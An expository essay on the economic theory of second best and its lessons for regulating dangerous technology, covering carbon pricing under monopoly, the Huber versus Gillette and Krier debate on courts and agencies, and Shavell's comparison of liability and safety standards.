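# Legal and institutional design for technological risk under second-best conditions

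## What does "second best" mean for rules about dangerous technology?

The theory of second best, from welfare economics, concerns the choices lawmakers make while some defect in a market or an institution remains. Its main result is that a rule that would be right without the defect can do harm while the defect lasts. Lawmakers who deal with dangerous technology, from nuclear reactors to advanced AI systems, are nearly always in this position. They know less than the firms they regulate, they cannot collect damages from a bankrupt company, and their authority stops at the border.

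Carbon pricing shows how a sensible rule can go wrong. The usual remedy for carbon pollution is to charge producers for the full damage caused by each ton they emit. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) simulated this charge for American cement makers, using a model in which companies enter the market, invest and close down over time. The industry has two defects that a carbon charge would not fix. Each regional market has only a few sellers, who keep output low and prices high. Foreign plants, which would not pay the charge, had also been supplying more than a fifth of the cement.

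In the simulations, the charge backfired over a wide range. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* gives the main figures. With carbon damage at $30 a ton, a scheme that made firms buy a permit for every ton left society $18 billion worse off than no scheme. Some domestic plants closed, the surviving firms gained more power over prices, and equally dirty imports replaced a good part of the lost output. With damage at $45 a ton, the best tax was only $15 inland and $5 near the coasts, where the imports land. Adding a tax on the carbon in imports raised the best coastal charge to $25, because it dealt with one of the two defects. An earlier draft, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan's *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2013), does not count the benefit of idle kilns no longer emitting soot and sulfur dioxide, so it makes the charge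 look somewhat worse than it is.

### Terms

Risk combines the chance of a harm with its size. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the harm a cement kiln's carbon emissions do to people who neither made nor bought the cement.

The first best is the outcome a society would choose if it could meet every condition for an ideal result. The second best is the best outcome attainable when it cannot meet one or more of those conditions. A binding constraint is a defect that a given reform cannot remove and must take as fixed. Whether a defect is binding depends on who is making the reform. A monopoly is a binding constraint for an environmental agency, which has no power to break it up, but not necessarily for a competition authority or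 a legislature.

The law deals with harmful externalities in two main ways. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as standards, licences and tests.

### The theorem of 1956

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, economists at the London School of Economics, published the general result in 1956. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the first best, the other conditions are in general no longer worth meeting, even if the economy could still meet them.

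The proof relies on the ordinary calculus of maximising something within limits. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the quantities of everything the economy makes, let W be the welfare they yield, and let T = 0 express the limit that resources and technology set. A planner who maximises W within that limit arrives at one condition for each good:

Wᵢ = λTᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the extra welfare from a little more of good i, Tᵢ is the extra resources it uses up, and λ is a number common to all goods. The last unit of every good is worth what it costs. Now add one more constraint, C = 0. In Lipsey and Lancaster's illustration it is a monopolist who charges k times the cost of the last unit and whom nobody can stop. The conditions become:

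Wᵢ = λTᵢ + μCᵢ

The number μ measures how much the added constraint hurts, and Cᵢ measures how strongly good i affects that constraint. The added term is zero only if μ or Cᵢ is zero. Otherwise the old rule, that worth should equal cost, is generally wrong for good i, even though nothing is wrong in that good's market.

Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, considers an economy with three goods that matter equally to consumers. One good carries a 10% tax that nobody can repeal, another carries no tax, and the government controls the tax on the third. The best rate for the third good is about 4.6% rather than zero, because the fixed tax has driven buyers away from the first good and a modest tax on the third sends some of them back. Abolishing any tax of up to 9.6% on the third good makes people worse off, though an adviser who knew only the ideal rules would recommend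 it.

There is no general rule for which way to adjust. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) restates the 1956 article's tariff example, in which a country has a fixed duty on one import and must choose the duty on another. The best choice may be a higher duty, a lower one or a subsidy, depending on which goods consumers treat as substitutes and which they use together.

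The words "in general" also leave room for exceptions. The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that a defect in one part of an economy is no reason to change the rules in an unconnected part. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, cases where anyone has shown that two parts are unconnected. In another well-known exception, an ideal condition survives. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain assumptions, a government that can tax each good separately but cannot hand out money independently of what people do should still want production to be efficient (Hammond 2000, *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*). The second-best theorem therefore removes a presumption in favour of ideal rules without showing that any particular one is wrong, and economists still dispute how much practical guidance remains.

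Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had both made the point in passing before Lipsey and Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best* (reprinted in 1973), and James Meade had supplied the name in *Trade and Welfare* (1955), a book of detailed cases. Lipsey and Lancaster presented their article as the general statement of an idea that economists in separate fields kept rediscovering. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares the participants' memories. Lipsey recalled having the idea while reading an article on customs unions, and said Lancaster produced a proof the same afternoon. Harry Johnson, an editor of the journal that published the article, made them combine their drafts, and in a 1972 letter he claimed the idea as his own. The haste led to mistakes in the printed mathematics, which later reprints correct.

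### A monopolist that does harm

The cement result has a simpler relative that fits on one page. A single firm sells a product that nobody else makes. If it offers Q units, buyers will pay a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 30 of harm to outsiders. One more unit is therefore worth 100 − Q to its buyer and costs society 50, a net gain of 50 − Q. Adding up these gains from the first unit to the last gives total welfare:

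W = 50Q − Q²/2

Welfare is highest at an output of 50, but a monopolist has no reason to choose that output. To sell one more unit, it must lower the price of all its units, so the extra revenue is only 100 − 2Q. It stops where that equals its own cost of 20, at an output of 40.

| Arrangement | Output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
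| Monopoly, tax of 30 per unit | 25 | 75 | 937.5 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Competition, tax of 30 per unit | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly, subsidy of 20 per unit | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

The firm ignores the harm to outsiders, which leads it to produce too much, but it also restricts output to keep the price up, which leads it to produce too little. Without intervention, these effects nearly cancel, and output is only 10 short of the ideal. The textbook tax of 30 makes the firm take account of the harm, but the firm still restricts output to keep the price up, so output drops to half the ideal. Competition alone ends that restriction but leaves the harm unchecked, so output is too high. Either reform alone gives a worse result than no reform, but the two together bring output to the ideal.

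If the monopoly has to stay, the best instrument is a subsidy of 20 for each unit the polluter sells. Few legislatures would want to vote for it, because it costs taxpayers 1,000 and raises the firm's profit from 1,600 to 2,500 for a social gain of 50. If raising the money wastes even 5% of it, this subsidy's social gain disappears. The agency may also have no power to pay it. Fowlie and colleagues note that economists have traditionally assumed that environmental regulators cannot subsidise the industries they oversee. Without that power, the best the agency can do is leave the firm untaxed, which keeps social welfare at 1,200.

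The subsidy achieves the ideal outcome here because only one quantity needs to be set, and one policy instrument is enough to set it. Turnovsky, in *Theory of Second Best*, observes that governments can sometimes fully correct a defect this way but more often have too few instruments.

How far does the conclusion depend on the number 30? Call the harm per unit h. The ideal output is then 80 − h, a monopolist facing a tax of t makes (80 − t)/2, and the two are equal when

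t = 2h − 80

With h at 30, the formula gives the subsidy of 20. With h at 60, it gives a tax of 40, which is still below the harm, much as in the cement study. The full textbook tax beats no tax only when h is above about 53. This largely explains an old disagreement that Fowlie and colleagues recount. James Buchanan argued in 1969 that the full tax is appropriate only where firms compete. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that in practice the gains from taxing pollution would probably far exceed the losses from monopoly. Both can be right about different industries. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) likewise found that the tax can still help a monopolised market if the monopoly's own distortion is small.

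The example is a weak guide to technology because it assumes that the only way to reduce harm is to make less of the product. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, objected to this assumption, arguing that if smoke does the damage, the tax should normally fall on the smoke, because a tax on the product gives the factory no reason to burn its fuel more cleanly. Developers can likewise make reactors and AI systems safer without building fewer of them. Where safety is cheap to improve, a charge on the harm itself does more good than the table suggests.

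The row for untaxed competition has a real counterpart in the oil market, where the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a cartel, restricts supply to raise prices. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares oil production from 1970 to 2021 with what a fully competitive market would have produced. It estimates that market power prevented about 67.7 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions and so avoided some $4 trillion in climate damage, more than the cartel cost the world through distorted production. The cartel also increased some emissions by holding back its own cheap and fairly clean oil, which left room for dirtier fields elsewhere, but this effect was much smaller. The paper does not recommend OPEC as climate policy, and it leaves out what the cartel took from consumers. Still, its result means that breaking up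 the cartel without doing anything about carbon would probably have made the climate worse.

Damages would have the same effect as the tax. If courts make the monopolist pay 30 for every unit, its cost per unit rises from 20 to 50 and its output falls to 25. Markovits (1996), in *Monopoly and the Allocative Inefficiency of First-Best-Allocatively-Efficient Tort Law*, raised this problem in accident law. Few others have done so, and Ashford (2015), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, regrets that writers on law and economics generally ignore the theorem.

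### The looser legal meaning

Lawyers often use "second best" to mean the best law that can pass when the ideal one can't, usually for political reasons. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Second Best* (2003), an introduction for law students, describes this everyday sense. Aiming for such a law is sensible, but the economists' result is less obvious. When one rule is stuck away from its ideal setting, some of the rules that can still be changed should move away from theirs too.

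Confusing the two can reduce welfare. A lawmaker who cannot break up the monopoly might settle for a tax on the harm as the second best, reasoning that it is at least half of the ideal programme. The tax would lower welfare from 1,200 to 937.5.

The Legal Theory Lexicon entry suggests asking of every second-best argument which variable cannot be changed, and why. Asking why guards against a double standard about what is politically possible. The entry's example is the claim that reparations for slavery are the second-best remedy because a just economic order is politically impossible. That argument works only if reparations could pass, and they may be just as impossible. Similarly, someone who rejects a licensing law for dangerous technology because the legislature would never enact it, and proposes a liability law instead, needs to explain why the same legislature would enact the liability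 law.

### Constraints that recur in technological risk

The theorem applies beyond markets and prices. In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey stresses that it holds for any goal that someone tries to maximise, and gives cleaner city air as an example. Reducing accidents is another such goal. The conditions that can't be changed differ from field to field, and six come up often for dangerous technology.

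Missing knowledge is the most basic constraint. The regulator in the example could do nothing useful without knowing that the harm was 30 and not 60, and with a new technology it may be that nobody knows the harm, including the firm. Lipsey argues that innovators often face uncertainty to which they cannot attach probabilities, and that while technology is changing this way, nobody can even define the best use of resources until the results are known. *Second-Best Theory (2017)*, a survey of sixty years of work, lists limited government information among the main constraints that modern research takes as its starting point.

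Insolvency limits what liability can do, since a firm with $10 million cannot pay for a $1 billion accident and so has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. Weak enforcement limits regulation in a similar way. If violations have a one-in-ten chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters a firm that considers only the expected fine about as much as a certain fine of $100,000. Inspectors and courts also make mistakes.

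Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Broad discretion is valuable if an agency is independent, but may be worse than a crude fixed rule if the agency is captured. Politics rules out some measures altogether, probably including the subsidy to the polluter. It is also the constraint most open to the double standard, because an election or an accident can change political limits but not a firm's lack of money.

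Foreign competition constrains regulation, as it does in the cement industry. A strict domestic rule can move production to places where the rule does not apply, and the harm may come back across the border, as carbon emissions do.

These constraints usually occur together, and easing one can make another worse. If a government hires inspectors from the industry because nobody else understands the technology, for example, it gains expertise but also raises the risk of regulatory capture.

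## How can lawmakers choose between institutions that all make mistakes?

A lawmaker who takes the theorem of second best seriously may never recommend anything. Every reform leaves some defects in place, any one of them could turn the expected gain into a loss, and nobody has time to check them all. Donohue (1998), in *Some Thoughts on Law and Economics*, called the theorem "at once fascinating and paralyzing" for this reason. The theorem undermines much of economics without offering a clear replacement.

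In a *Chicago-Kent Law Review* symposium organised by the law professor Richard Markovits, Donohue discussed one of Markovits's examples, in which courts start making factories pay for what they discharge into rivers but not for smoke. Some factories then switch to processes that pollute the air instead. Markovits had written that the new rule is as likely to lower welfare as to raise it. Donohue replied that this is true only in the sense that any two outcomes are equally likely to someone who knows nothing about them. A few facts change the odds; for instance, if the smoke does a tenth of the damage that the discharge did, the rule is probably worth having.

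He also worried that polluters' lawyers would use the theorem, since they can always point to some other defect in the economy and urge the legislature to wait. Donohue doubted that theory would settle many disputes. He thought the deregulation of American airlines and telephones had gone well, although the theorem gave little reason to expect it. He also thought that careful study of the effects of such interventions would persuade policymakers more than an arcane proof.

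Markovits replied in *Second-Best Theory and the Obligations of Academics* (1998), but he had already proposed a way past the paralysis in the symposium's introduction, *Second-Best Theory and Law & Economics* (1998). There he criticises most economists for analysing a defect as if it were the only one in the economy, which he calls first-best analysis. Second-best analysis would use perfect data to trace how every defect interacts with every other, which he considers attractive but unaffordable. He recommends third-best analysis, which means doing a piece of research only if it is likely to improve the decision by more than it costs. In *The General Theory of Second Best and Economic-Efficiency Analysis*, Markovits (2015) counts among those costs the resources the research uses, the harm from delaying the decision, and the waste involved in raising the money. He sets out the procedure in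 29 steps.

Suppose a rule on a new pesticide would gain society $100 million if the pesticide is harmful and lose $60 million if it is harmless, and the two are equally likely. Adopting the rule at once has an expected value of $20 million. A study that settled whether the pesticide is harmful would let the regulator adopt the rule only where it helps, which has an expected value of $50 million, so the study is worth up to $30 million. If waiting for the results costs $10 million when the pesticide is harmful, the study is worth up to $25 million. If the rule would lose only $5 million when the pesticide is harmless, the study would be worth at most $2.5 million even without any delay, and the regulator should probably just adopt the rule.

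Uncertainty about other defects doesn't justify inaction. The procedure's weakness is that someone has to estimate a study's value before it is done, and an official who dislikes the rule can inflate the estimate. The procedure also takes a lot of work. In *The Allocative Efficiency of Shifting from a Negligence System*, Markovits (1998) applied it to the single question of whether injurers should pay for all the harm they do or only when they were careless. He needed about 120 pages and still called the result partial and preliminary.

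No judge could do that between hearings. Thomas Ulen, another contributor to the symposium, proposed that judges consider how a rule affects the parties in front of them and that legislatures deal with effects that spread through the economy. Donohue found this sensible but objected that statutes are often vaguest where many scattered groups are fighting over such effects, which leaves judges to decide.

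The economist Richard Wagner has made the more basic objection that the theorem works only in theory. Its proof assumes a planner who knows everyone's wants and every limit on resources. No government has that information, so calculating second-best rules looks as hopeless as calculating ideal ones. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have calculated the exact right tax. It weakens the theorem's negative half less, because a lawmaker who cannot see all the defects has even less reason to trust a rule that assumes there are none.

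The theorem also applies to the bodies that make and apply the rules. Markovits gives the example of a trial. If jurors weighed evidence perfectly, judges should let them hear everything relevant. Since they don't, keeping some relevant evidence from them may produce more accurate verdicts. Similarly, fixing one fault in an agency may make its decisions worse if its other faults remain. A lawmaker who has shown that a market is failing therefore still has to consider the mistakes that whoever corrects the failure will make.

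### Comparing like with like

The usual mistake in choosing between institutions is to compare a real one with an ideal one. The economist Harold Demsetz named this the "nirvana" approach in 1969, when he criticized Kenneth Arrow's case for publicly funded research. Arrow had argued that private firms would spend too little on invention, because they can't insure themselves against failure or collect all the benefits of success, and that an ideal allocation would need government or some other non-profit body to pay for research. Demsetz objected that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal allocation. Every institution falls short of the ideal, so showing that the market does is not enough to show that government would do better. That also requires looking at how governments actually spend research money.

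Neil Komesar, a law professor, turned the objection into a method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He judges markets, courts and political bodies by the same test, which is whether the people affected have enough at stake, and find it easy enough, to take part. Suppose dust from a cement plant settles on eight neighbours. They can bargain with the owner, sue or lobby the town council, and any of these might work. If the dust spreads thinly over half a million people, each loses too little to bother, so bargaining, lawsuits and lobbying all fail. Komesar concludes that all these institutions tend to perform worse as the number of people and the complexity of the problem grow. Courts and agencies may therefore also handle badly a problem that the market handles badly.

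Comparisons of this kind rarely show that one institution is clearly better, but they make it harder to win an argument by listing only the faults of one institution and the virtues of its rival. Much of the American debate about dangerous technology in the 1980s took that form.

### Huber's case for the new

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), the engineer and lawyer Peter Huber observed that the US Congress told agencies to set safety standards for familiar hazards but required new ones to pass a screening before anyone could sell or build them.

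| | Old risks: standard setting | New risks: screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The agency | The company |
| Burden of proof | The agency must show harm | The company must show safety |
| Who pays for the evidence | The agency | The company |
| Effect of delay on the company | Puts off the cost of complying | Puts off all revenue |
| Concern for industry's costs | Usually some | Usually little |
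| Examples | Cars, coal, workplace chemicals | Aircraft, nuclear plants, new pesticides |

These differences in procedure lead to different results for similar dangers. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a carcinogen, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not shown a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration could reject a new food additive just by saying that it did not know whether the additive was safe. In 1981 the Court upheld a cotton dust standard that, by OSHA's own estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with the lung disease byssinosis. A stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. The nuclear regulator had no duty to consider cost when it withheld a licence.

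Screening can also keep out a safe product. A manufacturer that expects to make $19 million from a pesticide won't apply for approval if the tests cost $20 million. Since a large plant needs no more licences than a small one, screening favours big reactors over small ones, and broad-spectrum pesticides over more specific ones.

Huber's explanation is political. Cleaning up an old hazard costs identifiable companies money and takes away products that people are used to. Keeping out a new product seems harmless because the people it would have helped don't know what they are missing. He thinks the result is perverse, since most new products replace existing ones. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada did the opposite, so one of them presumably banned the safer product. The FDA rejected a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the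 drink, and it had no legal power to consider the many thousands of people injured each year by exploding glass bottles. Huber wanted a single agency for each group of substitutes, such as all sources of electricity, to compare their risks directly.

The argument depends on new products being safer than the ones they replace, and Huber says that they almost uniformly are. This may be true of the products that reach the market, but most of those on the market in 1983 had been through some screening, so their good record is weak evidence of what companies would have sold without it. Some new products, such as thalidomide, leaded petrol and asbestos insulation, caused serious harm. Huber's point about comparing substitutes doesn't depend on new products being generally safer, and it is the stronger part of his case.

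In *Safety and the Second Best* (1985), Huber turned from agencies to courts. He called a hazard a public risk if it is produced centrally or in bulk, spreads widely, and is largely beyond the understanding and control of the people who bear it. Nuclear plants and food additives are public risks, while wood stoves and cars are mostly private ones. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (Gillette and Krier, 1990) summarises his complaint about courts before arguing against it. In his view, jurors share the public's dislike of new and centralised technology, see the person a product injured but not the people it saved, and like to make rich defendants pay. He argues that heavy damages then raise the new product's price or drive it off the market, so buyers go back to something worse.

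Huber would leave private risks to the courts. For public risks he wanted judges to defer to expert agencies, so that a company that complied with a searching and complete regulatory scheme would owe no damages. He made the same case in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* (1986). This is surprising, because in 1983 he had praised the old system of lawsuits for at least making people prove harm, and had blamed agencies for shutting out safer products. The two positions are consistent only if the aim is to spare new products a second obstacle after they have passed the first. That makes sense if agency review is strict, but if it is lax, the lawsuit may be the only obstacle.

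### Who gets into court

The law professors Clayton Gillette and James Krier thought that Huber had focused on what happens in court and ignored how few people get there. They begin by noting that N. William Hines made nearly the same criticisms of courts as Huber in 1966, but concluded that courts deterred polluters too little. Hines had argued that judges cannot understand the science and that lawsuits arise too haphazardly to form a policy.

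Gillette and Krier separate two sources of error. Access bias affects whether victims manage to bring a claim, and process bias affects how judges and juries treat the claims that are brought. If victims sue easily and courts favour them, producers face too much liability, as Huber feared. If victims seldom sue and courts are hostile to them, producers face too little, as Hines believed. In the mixed cases, the two errors have opposite effects on liability, and lawmakers need evidence to know which is larger.

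In the model, access to the courts depends on whether victims choose to sue, which they do if the expected award, allowing for the chance of losing, exceeds the cost of the suit. Public risks make this unlikely. They spread harm thinly, so each victim may have lost less than a lawsuit costs. The illness may appear twenty years after the exposure, when evidence has vanished and the legal deadline has passed. Several companies may have released the same chemical, so a victim may be unable to prove which one caused the illness. And if one victim's suit forces a factory to clean up, all the neighbours benefit, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for the suit.

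Huber's side could answer that lawyers solve these problems by combining thousands of victims' claims into a class action in return for a share of the award. Gillette and Krier reply that lawyers also have a threshold for taking a case. A lawyer who expects to spend $500,000 and receive 25% of the award will refuse any case with an expected recovery below $2 million, however useful it would be to society. Many lawyers prefer car-crash cases to toxic-exposure cases, which take much more work. A lawyer who does take a toxic-exposure case may accept a low settlement in return for a good fee, because scattered clients can't monitor what their lawyer is doing.

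For the sake of argument, they then grant Huber that courts are too generous to the victims who do arrive. Their conclusion rests on a simple product, though they give it in words. Let H be the harm a company does, s the share of that harm for which victims bring successful claims, and m the ratio of the award to the true damage. The company expects to pay

L = s × m × H

The company's total payment equals the harm it causes when m = 1/s, where s is the share of the harm for which victims win awards and m is the ratio of those awards to that share of the harm. If victims win awards for only a quarter of the harm, awards four times too large would give the company the right incentive. Reducing the awards to their proper size while three quarters of the harm still goes unclaimed would be an example of the second-best theorem, in which correcting one error makes the outcome worse because another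 remains. The company would then pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes.

They attach the condition that claims must enter the courts more or less at random, so that every producer of public risks feels the threat of an outsized award. Their own account of lawyers makes this doubtful, because lawyers pick the cases that pay, and companies can often tell which ones those are. A solvent drug maker then pays too much in large awards, which do little to restrain a small chemical plant that pays nothing because no lawyer would bother to sue it.

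Richard Craswell raised another difficulty, which Gillette and Krier report in a long footnote. Mistakes that seem to cancel out in a company's accounts may not cancel out in its behaviour. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm. Courts hold a careless company liable four times in ten. They also hold a careful one liable, wrongly, three times in ten, because some of its neighbours fall ill from other causes. With damages at $10 million, carelessness costs the company $4 million on average and care costs it $3 million. The precaution therefore saves $1 million in damages, and the company won't spend $2 million on it. If p and q are the chances of liability for the careless and the careful company, and D is the award, then the reward for taking care is

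(p − q) × D

while the careful company still expects to pay qD. Doubling the damages would raise the reward to $2 million, just enough to pay for the precaution, but would also raise the careful company's bill to $6 million. It might close down instead. So wrongful verdicts can produce too little care and too much liability at once, and larger awards help with only one of these. The happy offset that Gillette and Krier describe works when courts miss many guilty companies but seldom convict innocent ones.

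They admit that they have not measured any of this, and claim only that Huber hasn't either. They say he must justify the change because he is the one who wants it. That rule is reasonable, but their argument depends heavily on it. When there is little evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses, as Huber had said of companies facing a screening agency.

### Whom the agencies listen to

Gillette and Krier then examine agencies at the same two stages. An agency does not have to wait for anyone to sue, which Huber considered a decisive advantage. But it depends on outsiders for data, arguments and political support, and its staff depend on them for future jobs. The features of public risk that keep victims out of court also keep them from supplying these things. Half a million people who each face a small chance of illness in twenty years will not pay for a toxicologist or travel to a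 hearing, but a dozen manufacturers who know one another, belong to a trade association and have millions at stake will do both. The agency's view of the public interest can therefore tilt towards the manufacturers even without bribery.

In one respect, victims may fare worse with agencies than with courts. A single injured person has some reason to sue for damages but almost no hope of changing a regulation. Producers, by contrast, can't normally start a damages suit over their own product, but they can begin trying to influence an agency years before the public has heard of a problem.

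Gillette and Krier acknowledge an awkward exception in another footnote. Drug regulators may be too strict, because people blame an official who approves a drug with visible side effects but hardly notice the patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug. Gillette and Krier expect steady industry pressure to reduce this strictness over time, especially where the harm appears long after the officials have left. They offer little evidence for this prediction.

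Some legal scholars wanted to keep agencies in charge but have judges oversee them. Stewart (1986), in *The Role of the Courts in Risk Management*, distinguished between reviewing an agency's decision, ordering a halt to a hazardous activity, and hearing other claims directly, and "deference" could mean something different in each. The federal appeals judge David Bazelon thought judges should make agencies disclose their evidence, assumptions and doubts for scientists and legislators to check, rather than settle scientific disputes themselves. Judges need little technical skill for this kind of review. It probably also helps with one-sided information, but only if someone on the other side has the resources to read the file.

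### What counts as a risk

Gillette and Krier think that even an agency free of all outside influence would allow too much public risk by the public's own standards, because experts and ordinary people mean different things by "risk." Experts mostly count expected deaths and illnesses. Psychologists led by Paul Slovic found that experts' ratings of thirty hazards closely followed the yearly death tolls, while other people's ratings did not. Mistaken estimates of deaths don't fully explain the difference, since students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, yet guessed that it killed very few people in an ordinary year. They were responding to other features, such as whether people choose the risk, whether they understand it, and how bad the worst accident could be.

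Gillette and Krier defend each of these concerns. People who choose a risk usually know something about it and can back out. Delayed harm lets the responsible officials retire before anyone can hold them to account, and irreversible harm rules out learning by trial and error. The victims of a broken dam have suffered a wrong as well as a misfortune. Their best example, on catastrophe, compares two policies. One carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people scattered across the country, and the other a 1-in-1,200 chance of wiping out a city of 100,000. The first has the higher expected toll, 100 deaths against about 83. A reasonable person might still accept the extra 17 expected deaths as a kind of insurance premium, because the loss of a city also destroys a community and everything its survivors belonged to.

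The comparison is flawed because the holder of an insurance policy pays the premium, but the 17 here are other people, who may never have agreed to die to avoid a catastrophe. If dread of reactors keeps coal plants running, the people who live downwind of those plants are harmed. Huber had also foreseen this line of argument. He wrote that an agency with limited staff will make no progress if it has to weigh dread, fairness and jobs for every hazard, and that under a screening system this means keeping old risks and shutting out new ones.

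This part of the disagreement is about values, so experiments can't settle it. Experts can at most separate it from the factual part. Engineers should judge whether a reactor is likely to kill ten people or ten thousand, and dread is not evidence on that question. But they have no special authority on how much worse it is to lose ten thousand people together than one at a time. Gillette and Krier therefore distrust rule by experts, but they are about as sceptical of making risk decisions through popular participation.

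### What later evidence adds

The best early evidence on how many victims sue came from hospitals. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 New York patient records from 1984 and reported in 1991 that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries had led to a malpractice claim. Gillette and Krier expected suing to be comparatively easy for private risks, which include medical injuries, so this low rate strongly supports their argument about access to the courts. The study also supports Craswell's worry, because most of the claims the researchers traced came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury.

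The courts seem to correct part of this. In a 2006 study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims, David Studdert and colleagues found that patients received payment in 73% of the cases where a medical error had injured them and in 28% of those without an error. In Craswell's terms, p is well above q for the claims that are filed, though the gap is smaller than one would like.

Asbestos is a major counterexample on access to the courts. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, and defendants and insurers had spent some $70 billion, according to the RAND Corporation. Once lawyers had established what the companies knew and which diseases asbestos causes, each further claim cost little to bring, and many came from people who were not yet ill. The barrier that Gillette and Krier describe is real for the first case of its kind but may almost vanish by the thousandth, which usually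 comes decades after the exposure.

The litigation record supports Huber's criticism of the court process less than he expected, but does not refute it. Sykes, in *Reformulating Tort Reform*, a review of Huber's 1988 book *Liability*, found it a good account for lay readers of how the law had moved towards plaintiffs, with little that was new to specialists. Theodore Eisenberg and James Henderson, whom Gillette and Krier cite, were already finding that product cases had begun to turn in favour of defendants. Even when courts reach the right verdict, however, the cost of litigation can drive a useful product off the market, as happened with Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker, Merrell Dow, won nearly all of the lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects, and one of them led the Supreme Court in 1993 to tell judges to screen scientific testimony more carefully. Yet the company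 had stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of fighting the lawsuits. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again, under a new name, thirty years later.

Agencies have not consistently allowed too much public risk either. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the cost of more than 500 ways of saving lives. The typical measure to control toxins cost $2.8 million for each year of life it saved, against $48,000 for measures to prevent injuries and $19,000 for medical treatment. Not all of these measures were in force, so the figures reflect the available options as well as agencies' choices. Still, they fit poorly with the view that producers always win, and better with Huber's complaint that regulators are strict in the wrong places. Komesar allowed that a frightened majority sometimes has more influence than a concentrated industry.

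### Questions to put to a reform

Huber proposed that companies that follow an agency's rules should owe no damages. Whether this is a good idea depends on the product, and the dispute suggests how to find out.

A lawmaker first needs to know which defect the reform won't fix. When a pollutant causes cancer after twenty years, the victims are scattered and don't know who they are, and moving the decision from courts to an agency doesn't change that. The lawmaker then needs to know in which direction each institution errs. Courts deter too little because few victims will sue, and the agency probably requires too little because few will attend its hearings. These errors compound, and the occasional large verdict is one of the few things that offsets them. Abolishing such verdicts would make polluters more careless.

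The same questions lead to a different answer for a new drug with rare but obvious side effects. Here, the defect lawmakers cannot remove is that nobody sees the patients who go without the drug. An official who fears blame is likely to be too strict, and juries who see only the injured patient may add to the problem. These errors also compound, but they lead to too little use of the drug. Protecting the company from lawsuits over an approved drug may then save lives, provided it gave the agency honest data.

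## When should the law use liability, safety standards or both?

Courts and agencies err in different ways, so using both might make up for some of the errors of each. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that should determine how much to rely on lawsuits and how much on rules: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

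People who create a risk often know more about it than regulators do, which favours liability. A homeowner who fells a tree knows better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, and having to pay for the damage gives the homeowner a good reason to be careful. The case for safety standards is stronger when an agency can easily learn what precautions are needed, as with pasteurising milk, or when assessing the risk takes expertise that the people creating it may lack. A small manufacturer, for example, may not have the medical expertise to judge whether a chemical causes cancer.

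Regulation tends to work better than liability when those who cause harm can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. A dam collapse or a hotel fire can cause more damage than the owner can pay for, and victims seldom sue when harm is spread thinly across many people, as Gillette and Krier argued. Shavell thinks the law broadly follows this pattern, since it leaves everyday accidents mostly to the courts and regulates major hazards to health and the environment. The evidence for this is a handful of well-chosen examples, and industry lobbying could explain some of them just as well.

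Liability tends to cost less to administer than safety standards, because courts act only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a $2,000 sprinkler system that lowers a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. An agency that inspects every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. A court spends the same amount per check, but checks only after a fire. Because the threat of damages persuades restaurants to install sprinklers, only 1% have a fire, and the average cost is $5 per restaurant. Random inspection narrows the gap. With a $100,000 fine, inspecting 2% of restaurants is just enough to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant.

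The example assumes that a court can check for sprinklers as cheaply as an inspector can. If a lawsuit costs several times as much as an inspection, random inspection is cheaper. Lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

### Firms that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects the incentive to be careful. Suppose a restaurant owner has only $10,000. Without sprinklers, the owner has a 4% chance of losing it all, an expected loss of $400, and so won't spend $2,000 on sprinklers.

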